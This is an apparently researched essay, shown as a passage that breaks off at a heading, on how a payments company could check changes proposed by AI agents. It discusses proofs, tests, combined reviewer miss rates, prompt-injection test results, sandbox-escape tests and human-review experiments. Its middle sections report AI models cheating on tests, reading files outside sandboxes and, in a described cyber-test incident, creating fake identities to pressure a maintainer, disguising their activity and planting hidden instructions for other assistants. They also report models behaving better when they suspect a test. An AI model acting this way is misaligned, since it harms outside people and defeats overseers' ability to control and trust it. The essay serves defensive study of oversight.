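Suppose the payments company wants a proof with the fix for double charges. An engineer first has to write a specification, a precise statement of what the change must and must not do. Let *n*(*p*) be the number of times the program charges for purchase *p*. The complaint was about charging twice, so the engineer writes:

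*n*(*p*) ≤ 1 for every purchase *p*

A program that never charges anyone meets this specification, because *n*(*p*) is always 0. The engineer therefore requires exactly one charge:

*n*(*p*) = 1 for every completed purchase *p*

The result depends on what counts as a purchase. Suppose the specification treats two charges of the same amount to the same card within a minute as one purchase. A customer who quickly buys two identical tickets then counts as making one purchase. The original faulty fix, which drops the second charge, gives *n*(*p*) = 1 and meets the specification. The kernel would accept a valid proof of this, even though the company would still be giving away the second ticket.

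Identifying each purchase by its order number rules out the faulty fix. However, a hostile change could charge once per order and still charge the wrong amount, or send the card number somewhere it should not go. The engineer can specify the amount and add an allowlist of addresses the program may contact. Each addition rules out a harm that somebody has thought of, but Saltzer and Schroeder's difficulty remains, because nobody can confirm from a list of requirements that it is complete.

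A hostile model can read the specification and look for gaps that an honest model might fall into only by accident. The company therefore has to write the specification itself, and it helps if someone tries to think of harmful programs that would meet it.

A proved program can also differ from the one that runs. ammkrn, the developer of nanoda, points out that users of a compiled program must trust that the mathematical model matches the code and that the compilers preserve the code's meaning.

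### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The program meets its specification on every input the specification covers | The specification omits a harm, or the checker or compiler is faulty |
| Exhaustive check | The program gives the specified result on every possible input | The specification omits a harm, or the running system differs from the one checked |
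| Tests | The program gave the expected results on the inputs tried | The program misbehaves on any other input |
| Reading | A person found nothing wrong | The person missed something |

An exhaustive check can be as strong as a proof, but it works only when there are few possible inputs. Suppose the fix decides whether to drop a charge from four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the order numbers match. There are only 16 combinations, so the company can try them all. Suppose instead that it uses two amounts, each from one cent to $10,000, and the number of seconds between the charges, with 86,400 possible values. That makes about 86 million billion combinations, which would take about 2,700 years to try at a million a second.

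Reading the change comes last because a person can miss a defect in any line. But a reader does not need a full specification of correct behavior, and may notice that the fix gives away tickets even though nobody wrote a rule against it.

### Tests that the proposer can see

Tests are good evidence when nobody has fitted the program to them. Suppose a fix mishandles 1% of purchases. After the agent has finished, the company chooses 500 purchases at random and tests the fix on them. The chance that all 500 tests pass is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

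This calculation no longer applies if the proposer can see the tests beforehand, because it can write code that handles those 500 purchases correctly and mishandles many others. If it chooses which tests to run, it can leave out the ones that would fail. If it writes the tests, it also decides what counts as the right answer. Even an honest proposer that mistakes two identical tickets for a duplicate charge may write a test that passes only if the program drops the second charge.

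The company can keep some tests hidden and run them where the proposed code cannot alter them or their results. It also has to limit repeated attempts, because each pass or failure reveals something about the hidden tests. Stripe's rule that work goes back to an engineer after a second failed round has the side effect of limiting attempts.

Hidden tests still offer little protection against a rare harm. If a change mishandles only one purchase in a billion, a million random tests will all pass about 99.9% of the time. An accidental bug that rare may do little damage, but a hostile proposer could choose the purchase where the damage is greatest.

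Anthropic found that more capable models are better at getting around unwritten restrictions, which suggests that agents may exploit weak tests. Reports from formal mathematics are less worrying. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, warned that an AI could make a proof look believable when it was not, sometimes just by starting from contradictory assumptions. Such cases had been rare. A year later, Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. These reports are weak evidence about ordinary tests, which are usually much easier to cheat than Lean's kernel.

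### What Rice's theorem rules out

No tool can read every possible change and always determine correctly whether the resulting program is safe. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem says that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it behaves that way.

The reason is again the halting problem, since a program might charge a card twice only after some long calculation finishes.

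So any automatic reviewer will sometimes give a wrong answer, give no answer, or reject a harmless program. A human reviewer who follows a fixed procedure has the same limitation. The company can still require a proof with every change, because Lean's kernel only has to check the proof, not find it.

Engineers can make programs easier to check by restricting what they may contain. Necula's packet filters could not contain loops, so they were certain to finish. A simple tool can also check the text of a change, for instance to see whether it edits a file outside one folder.

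### Changes that need no trust today

For some kinds of change, a company can already do without trust in the proposer:

- Mathematical results, if people can check the statement and its definitions.
- Rewrites that must behave exactly like existing code, if someone can prove that the two match. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the original checking algorithm. A rewrite like this can also preserve the original's mistakes.
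- Small decisions with few enough possible inputs for the company to try them all.
- Choices from a fixed list of settings, if the company has established that every combination is safe.
- Code that only has to obey a narrow policy, such as which memory it may use.

The fix for double charges can be only partly checked without trusting its author. The company could prove that each completed order leads to one charge of the right amount, and that the program contacts only approved addresses. Someone would still have to decide whether those requirements cover everything that matters to the company and its customers.

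## How the failure rates of several safeguards combine

For most changes to live software, no single check can rule out every problem, so companies use several and hope that one catches what another misses. A second check adds less when it misses the same problems as the first.

Suppose agents at the payments company propose 10,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful. An engineer who catches 80% of harmful changes lets 2 through. If a second engineer is equally skilled and makes mistakes independently of the first, an average of 0.4 harmful changes get through both reviews. But if both engineers miss the same changes, the second review adds no protection and 2 still get through.

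The general rule is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Multiplying the two average miss rates, 0.2 × 0.2, is correct only if the second engineer does as well on the changes the first one missed as on any others. The second engineer could do better on those changes, for instance by specialising in flaws the first tends to overlook, but more often there are reasons to expect the second engineer to do worse.

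### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers encountered this problem in machines with backup parts. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe common-cause failures as multiple failures with a shared cause, which can cancel the benefit of a backup. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to software in digital control systems. Its definition also requires a coupling mechanism, which is whatever exposes several components to the same cause. If a false description of a change misleads two engineers, the coupling mechanism is that both read it before the code. Two AI models that review the same change can also share blind spots.

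The beta-factor model gives a simple way to include this in the calculation. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If each engineer misses a harmful change with probability *q*, then approximately:

P(both miss) ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

The first term is the chance that a shared cause defeats both engineers. The second is the chance that both miss the change for separate reasons. With *q* = 0.2 and 10 harmful changes, the illustration gives:

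| β | Chance that both engineers miss a harmful change | Harmful changes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 20% | 2 |

Extra reviewers reduce only the second term. If β is 0.1 for the whole group, even a hundred engineers would let through about 0.2 of the 10 harmful changes.

Shared causes also matter more as reviewers improve. If each engineer missed only 1% of harmful changes and their misses were independent, both would miss 1 in 10,000. With a β of 0.1, both would miss about 11 in 10,000.

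ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* works through a similar case with two computer disks, either of which can do the job alone. Each has a failure rate of 0.017 a year, and β is 0.08. The chance that both fail within a year is 0.0016, more than five times the 0.0003 given by a calculation that ignores the shared cause.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, that a shared cause makes every component in the group fail. But a misleading description might fool only four of five reviewers. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* also covers models that allow for partial failures, such as the alpha-factor model. These have several parameters and need more data, so a company that cannot estimate β will struggle to use them.

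### Average and worst case

Two engineers who never influence each other can still miss the same changes, because some flaws are harder for everyone to see. In another illustration, three quarters of harmful changes contain pricing errors, which each engineer catches 95% of the time. The rest contain timing errors, which each catches 35% of the time. Each engineer still catches 80% of harmful changes on average.

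For any one type of flaw, the engineers' mistakes are independent. Yet together they let through about 1.1 of the 10 harmful changes, not 0.4, and nearly all of those contain timing errors. In general, when the miss rate *q* varies from one type of flaw to another:

P(both miss) = (average of *q*)² + variance of *q*

Here this is 0.04 + 0.0675, or about 11%, roughly what the beta-factor model gives with a β of one half.

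This calculation assumes the usual mix of errors, but a hostile proposer can choose the mix. If all 10 harmful changes contain timing errors, 6.5 get past one engineer and 4.2 get past both. That is about ten times as many as the simple calculation predicted, even though the engineers are as skilled as before.

The relevant catch rate is therefore the rate for the hardest case the proposer can find, which may be easier to catch than the hardest case that exists. An agent that has read years of the engineers' review comments could know far more about what they overlook than an outsider who writes a single bug report. A hostile proposer may also submit more than 10 harmful changes, so neither the starting number nor the catch rate is fixed.

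An average failure rate can be much lower than the rate in a single scenario, as a test of prompt injection shows. Anthropic reported the test in July 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report that accompanied the model's release. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%. Probes, which look for injected instructions in what the model reads, cut the overall rate to 0.25%, but attacks still succeeded in one scenario.

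### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 9.5%. In Anthropic's results for Opus 4.7, the success rate was also about 0.1% for a single attempt, but only 5 to 6% for 100 "adaptive" attempts.

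Rounding could explain the difference. A single-attempt rate of 0.062% rounds to 0.1%, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 6% chance of at least one success. The figures therefore don't show that the attempts depended on each other.

Another possible explanation is that the model is weak in only a few situations. The test had 19 scenarios, according to Anthropic's system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.8. Suppose attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 18. The average success rate for a single attempt would be 0.1%. After 100 attempts, the average across all scenarios would be 4.5%, but an attacker in the weak scenario would succeed 85% of the time.

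The lower figure also does not show that attackers gain little by learning from their failures, because the attacks were not tailored to Opus 4.7. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the test, used attacks that people had developed against other models, chosen because they worked on several. Anthropic now considers the test too easy for recent models and its results noisy at such low success rates.

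Tests in which attacks succeed more often give clearer evidence that weakness is uneven. The table compares reported results with the formula's predictions, which assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. The figures for Opus 4.5, an earlier model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The coding and computer-use figures are for Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, against an automated attacker that refines its attacks.

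| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan benchmark | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 4.8 to 6.0% |
| Opus 4.7, coding | 2.34% | 200 | 99% | 60% |
| Opus 4.7, computer use | 0.46% | 200 | 60% | 7.1% |

Rounding cannot explain the gaps in the other three rows. Repeated attempts help the attacker less than the formula predicts because many of them are made against scenarios that are very hard to break or already broken. In the coding test, 16 of the 40 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts. In the computer-use test, the attacker succeeded in 1 of 14 scenarios. The payments company cannot rely on this pattern, because it has one bug page and does not know whether that page resembles a strong scenario or a weak one.

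Real attackers also face obstacles that these tests leave out. Anthropic points out that they usually do not know how the target system works, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and gets the attacker caught and shut out with probability *d*, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is *p*/(*p* + *d*). With illustrative values of 0.1% for *p* and 1% for *d*, this is about 9%, even with unlimited attempts. Without detection, it approaches 100% as attempts continue. Shutting an attacker out may be difficult on a public bug page, where they might return under another name.

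### Layers that affect each other

Anthropic combines its probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and writes that the two layers "fail independently" because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. An attack has to get past both, but that doesn't make their failures statistically independent. A passage that the probes miss because it resembles ordinary work may also lead to an action that the classifier misses for the same reason.

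With both layers on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 web-browsing scenarios. This is strong evidence that the combination works against those attacks, but it doesn't show how often each layer fails alone or whether they fail together. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of real scenarios, at 95% confidence.

A safeguard can make another failure more likely, and multiplying miss rates ignores this effect. When a classifier for cyber misuse flags a request to Claude Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In a coding test that Anthropic published in September 2026, the older model handled 95% of the requests, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Those requests may have been easier, but Anthropic attributes the poor overall result almost entirely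 to the switch. On a different benchmark, the switch made no noticeable difference.

### Reducing the size of the loss

So far the calculations have concerned only how often harm gets through. The expected loss also depends on how much each failure costs. For a faulty change that loses money steadily, a simple formula is:

loss = *r* × *s* × (time to notice + time to restore) + *K*

Here *r* is the loss per hour if every customer has the new version, *s* is the share of customers who have it, and *K* is damage that nobody can undo.

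Suppose the faulty fix gives away $2,000 of tickets an hour. The company takes 20 hours to notice and 4 to restore the old version, so it loses $48,000. Now suppose it first releases the fix to 5% of customers and can roll it back in 15 minutes. The company takes 40 hours to notice because there are fewer wrong sales to see, but it loses about $4,000, a twelfth as much, without any improvement in review.

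A hostile change could behave normally until every customer has it, in which case the trial release would reveal nothing. Rollback does nothing about *K*. The harms that Anthropic lists as irreversible in its tests are leaked private data, destroyed data, compromised systems and unintended financial transactions.

Delay can make some of these harms reversible. If the company holds unusual refunds for a day before sending the money, someone can cancel a fraudulent one. The delay helps only if a person or an automated check is likely to catch the problem during that day.

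Narrow permissions can prevent particular losses altogether. Anthropic lets users of its office agent make a folder read-only, or allow the agent to edit files but not delete them. For each session, the agent also gets a restricted access token that can be cancelled without affecting the user's own access. Each restriction prevents only some harms. For example, read-only access stops an agent from destroying records, but not from leaking them if it can send data out.

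The company can also limit what a bug fix can access after release. It could run the code that detects duplicate charges as a separate component that receives order numbers but never card numbers, so a hostile change to that code could not leak card numbers. Unlike multiplying catch rates, this limit does not require the company to know how good its reviewers are.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

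A company can use these formulas to compare two designs under the same assumptions. To calculate its actual risk, it would need several figures that nobody has published:

- The share of proposed changes in ordinary work that are harmful, for each kind of proposer. Harmful changes that nobody notices are missing from any count.
- The value of β for a working combination of engineers, tests and screening programs, especially against a hostile proposer. Catch rates for each safeguard alone cannot provide it.
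- The catch rate for the hardest flaw a capable proposer could find. An experiment can measure how well people detect the flaws that researchers chose, but a proposer may find harder ones.
- The number of attempts a real attacker would make before the company noticed, and how much the attacker would learn from each.
- The distribution of losses, including rare and irreversible ones. A few very large losses could outweigh all the ordinary ones.

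The success rate of prompt injection is the best-measured input, but even it changes with the test. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers would succeed against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. By September the figure was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks and Anthropic had included the switch to an older model.

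## Tests of models placed in restricted environments

Developers and government testers have begun to measure what models do at the edge of a restricted environment. A proposer gets out of isolation only if it tries to and succeeds:

P(gets out) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, given that it tries)

A test of inclination estimates how likely a model is to try to get out. Researchers leave or simulate a way out and count how often the model takes it. A test of strength estimates how likely an attempt is to succeed by having someone try hard to get out. Neither result can replace the other. A model that stays inside a sandbox full of holes has shown restraint, but that is not evidence that the sandbox could contain a model that tried to leave.

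The payments company mainly needs attempts to get around its restrictions to have a low chance of success, because a hijacked or misaligned model may well try. Most published figures instead measure how often models try.

### A deliberately weakened sandbox

In November 2026, Anthropic reported on a test of models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. The new Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

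The first two figures are practically equal, since reliably detecting a true difference that small would take about 120,000 scenarios per model. But 50 scenarios per model would be enough to show the fall from 39%.

At a rate of 3.1%, a company that ran 1,300 agent tasks a week would have about 40 crossings. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower, because few real tasks put an unsecured credential within the agent's reach. The test does not measure how often the models would escape a sound sandbox.

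### The UK cyber test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what new models can do. In July 2026 it set seven models a cyber security challenge, in which an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across two networks. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It had not told the agents to leave outside people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

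AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions occurred in one of its 35 runs, and AISI found no such actions in the 44 runs of the other five models.

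In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the change, and when someone publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's coding assistants. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

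An approval gate therefore stopped a proposer that was actively deceiving the reviewer. That is encouraging, but it is one case, and the maintainer was reviewing a stranger's contribution. A payments engineer has less reason to be suspicious, because they review work they requested from a tool they use every day. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

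No agent broke out of the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. The agents used a route that AISI had opened for another purpose, so the episode is evidence about what they were inclined to do. The evidence is rough, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The prompt does not fully explain the behavior, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

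The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had not built monitoring for the evaluation itself, although a week earlier it had reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

### Replaying the incident

During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas". One possible explanation was that it had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

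An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious change, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the results of the model's actions, so nobody was at risk. Separately, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

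The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the test, and that the internet connection was real. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every sample even with all 16 included.

Also adding a section that told the model not to attack cut this to 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers point out that an operator would often put such a ban in the system prompt or the user's request, where it may have more effect than in a summary. Even so, a written rule that works most of the time is a model-level safeguard, and the payments company could not treat it as a boundary.

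The evidence here counts against the explanation that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it read the evidence in a way that favored the conclusion that would let it finish the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave more clearly invalid justifications than any other model they compared. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files too. Every invalid justification they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

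The evidence for this diagnosis comes largely from the model's own answers and written reasoning, which may not reflect the actual causes of its behavior. The researchers also had no details of its training. The mismatch between its answers and actions is better supported, because finding it only requires comparing the two. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

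A company that vets an agent by asking what it would do could therefore get the right answers from a model that then misbehaves. Reading the agent's reasoning may not be enough either, because the models often attacked without any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. Such reasoning appeared in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model.

### A hundred simulated scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues generated 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Each scenario gave a model a cyber security challenge with a stated target and a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The researchers recorded how far the model went towards attacking someone outside the challenge, with an attempt to deliver harmful code to that person as the last stage.

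| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

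The score of zero is more reassuring for Opus 5.5 than for GPT-5.5, because Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might have attacked, and the two later OpenAI models did attack more often. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it often reached the limit on its working text before it finished.

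These rates are for agents stuck on hard hacking challenges, with cyber classifiers turned off. The researchers offer no evidence on how far the rates apply to other work. An agent fixing a double charge has far less reason to attack anybody, though if it cannot get its tests to pass, its position is somewhat similar to that of an agent stuck on a hacking challenge.

### The same model in different software

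A model's behaviour in a test can depend heavily on the set-up it runs in. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of isolation and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hard security tasks. It compared the bare research set-up with the system prompt and harness of ChatGPT, OpenAI's commercial product. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the propensity to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the production version.

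This is a ratio, so the remaining risk depends on the starting rate. If the model previously compromised infrastructure in half the tasks, a hundredfold drop would still leave about four cases in 898. If it started at 1%, there would probably be none. The word "can" also suggests that the drop was smaller in some comparisons. Since the harness and the prompt changed together, the result does not show which of them caused the drop.

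Still, a drop of this size is a good reason not to read AISI's percentages as rates for products people can buy. If the payments company runs a model in its own harness, it likewise cannot assume that it gets the protection OpenAI measured in ChatGPT's harness. A system prompt is also a model-level safeguard, so it may not hold against prompt injection.

### Whether the boundary holds

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Checking this requires tests of how strong the environments are, and fewer of these tests have public results. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it describes as the first benchmark to check systematically whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

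A month later, AISI reported a different kind of leak. It had put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform and taken steps to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research, all without leaving the sandbox. In Goguen and Meseguer's terms, the outside world was influencing what the agent could see. One trial with one agent can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that an agent can learn a lot about the people who will review its work even when a sandbox confines its actions.

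Other failures were discovered by accident. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated this as low severity. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox that the company had tested and validated, because they found flaws nobody had known about. Anderson's panel gave little weight to failed attacks because a system that withstands them can still have undiscovered flaws. OpenAI now plans to have its models test the isolation continuously, which would at least make the testers as inventive as the agents inside.

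Another approach is to assume that the sandbox will fail and keep critical controls and data outside it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent has already taken over its entire virtual machine, including the operating system. The supervising software runs in a second virtual machine, and the processor's hardware isolates the two from each other and from the host computer. Every file or network request from the agent must go through this second machine, which checks it against a policy, holds the credentials and keeps the log. The second machine is a reference monitor in the sense of Anderson's panel. An agent that completely controls its own machine still cannot change the policy, read the stored credentials or erase the log.

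The researchers built a working prototype and measured its speed on a development board that approximates the intended Arm hardware. File performance and the delay on small network messages worsened by less than 15%. Network bandwidth fell by half or more, but the researchers expect this to matter little for typical agent tasks. A company could probably accept these slowdowns.

However, the measurements cover only speed, and the security guarantee depends on the hardware, its firmware and everything in the second virtual machine working correctly. That machine contains a whole operating system kernel, the policy software and the programs that serve the agent's requests, so the trusted components are much larger than a proof checker's kernel. Some covert channels to the host also remain.

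Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude from their scope the correctness of what the agent produces and the misuse of services that the policy allows. If AISI had run its test inside Airlock with a policy that allowed contributions to GitHub, Airlock would have logged the malicious pull request and let it through, because it would have been a permitted request to a permitted service. A policy without GitHub on its allowlist would have stopped it, but so would a much simpler network filter. With GitHub allowed, Airlock would also let through the payments company's faulty fix as an ordinary pull request.

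### Models that suspect a test

If a model suspects that the situation is not real, it may behave differently and distort a test of what it is inclined to do. If it thinks its targets are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people, and the test will exaggerate the danger. It may also behave unusually well because it thinks someone is checking its conduct, in which case the test will hide the danger.

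GPT-6 Astra illustrates the first problem. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89% of its runs, its reasoning included the statement that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. Astra's 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, though its task did not permit the attacks even in a simulation.

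A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a simulation. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* describes a similar case, in which OpenAI models broke into a real website because it had the same name as the fictional company in their exercise. For this reason, AISI's researchers recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

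The second problem, that models suspect they are being tested, is harder to correct because it makes them look safer. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which checks conduct rather than skill, in only 2% of its runs of the 100 scenarios. Later Anthropic models attacked far less often but suspected an alignment test much more often. AISI's researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that by December, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test 96% of the time.

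Some arithmetic shows how little such a test may reveal. Let *a* be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, *t* its rate of misconduct in those runs, and *u* its rate in the rest. The measured rate is then:

*m* = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

With *a* at 96%, only about 4 runs in 100 provide any information about *u*, the rate that matters most for real use. A model that misbehaved in half of its unsuspecting runs and never in the others would score 2%, which looks excellent. Anthropic's 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandbox comes from a different test, so the formula can't be used to correct it. But a rate that low is not strong evidence of safety on its own, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

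The distortion would disappear if suspicion did not affect behaviour, that is, if *t* equalled *u*. Anthropic looked for such an effect in its models. An investigator examined transcripts using tools for reading a model's internal states, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It apparently had in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that these figures do not show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, which is what readers most need to know.

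A small outside experiment gives early evidence that a model may behave better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line to the prompt, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, another new Anthropic model, took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative. The experiment tested cheating on a task, not leaving a sandbox, and it told the models about the test rather than letting them guess. If the effect is real, test results for Fable 5.2 could understate its misconduct about fivefold in similar situations.

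A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the results less when the test measures how well the boundary holds. Testers can openly ask the model to get out, so it has nothing to gain by seeming well behaved unless it is holding back to make the boundary look stronger than it is. Human attackers can try the same boundary to help check for this.

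## Experiments on people who review and approve

An approval gate protects the payments company only if the engineer can tell a harmful change from a good one. Researchers have started to measure how well people do this, but companies rely on human approval far more than researchers have studied it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent systems in use ask people to approve actions as they come up, but only 5 of the 59 academic papers it analysed dealt with that kind of approval.

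### Defects that pass the checks

In the experiment closest to the payments engineer's job, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, October 2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code for each task. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before submitting the code, they had to get it to pass automatic checks. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

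In two of the six tasks the agent's code was correct. In another two it had a blatant defect, which made the checks fail and produced a comment pointing to the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. Participants could find a silent defect only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running a test that happened to expose it.

They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied enormously from task to task.

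| What the code should do | Silent defect | Found and fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a timetable | Merges back-to-back classes too | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attended more than one | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's latest status | Keeps the first reading it meets | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a person's first-listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
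| Merge duplicate tags | Separates tags that differ only in capital letters | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants' confidence hardly varied. They rated it at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, so the payments company learns very little when an engineer says they are sure about a change. The time spent on a task is more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

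Dissanayake and colleagues explain these results by separating three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as running the code or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found the defect and dealt with it.

Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases participants examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they found evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35 cases they didn't understand the evidence, and in four more they recognised the defect but couldn't fix it.

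A reviewer can send a change back without repairing it. Counting those four cases as successes for this reason raises the detection rate to 45%, but more than half of the defects still get through. Most of the failures came from checking the wrong thing. A log showing that the engineer opened the file and ran some tests would look much the same whether or not they checked the right thing.

The experiment used small, artificial tasks, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. An engineer who has worked on the payments program for years might do better. But two thirds of the tasks contained a defect of some kind, which gave participants more reason to be suspicious than an engineer usually has.

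### Approving an agent's actions

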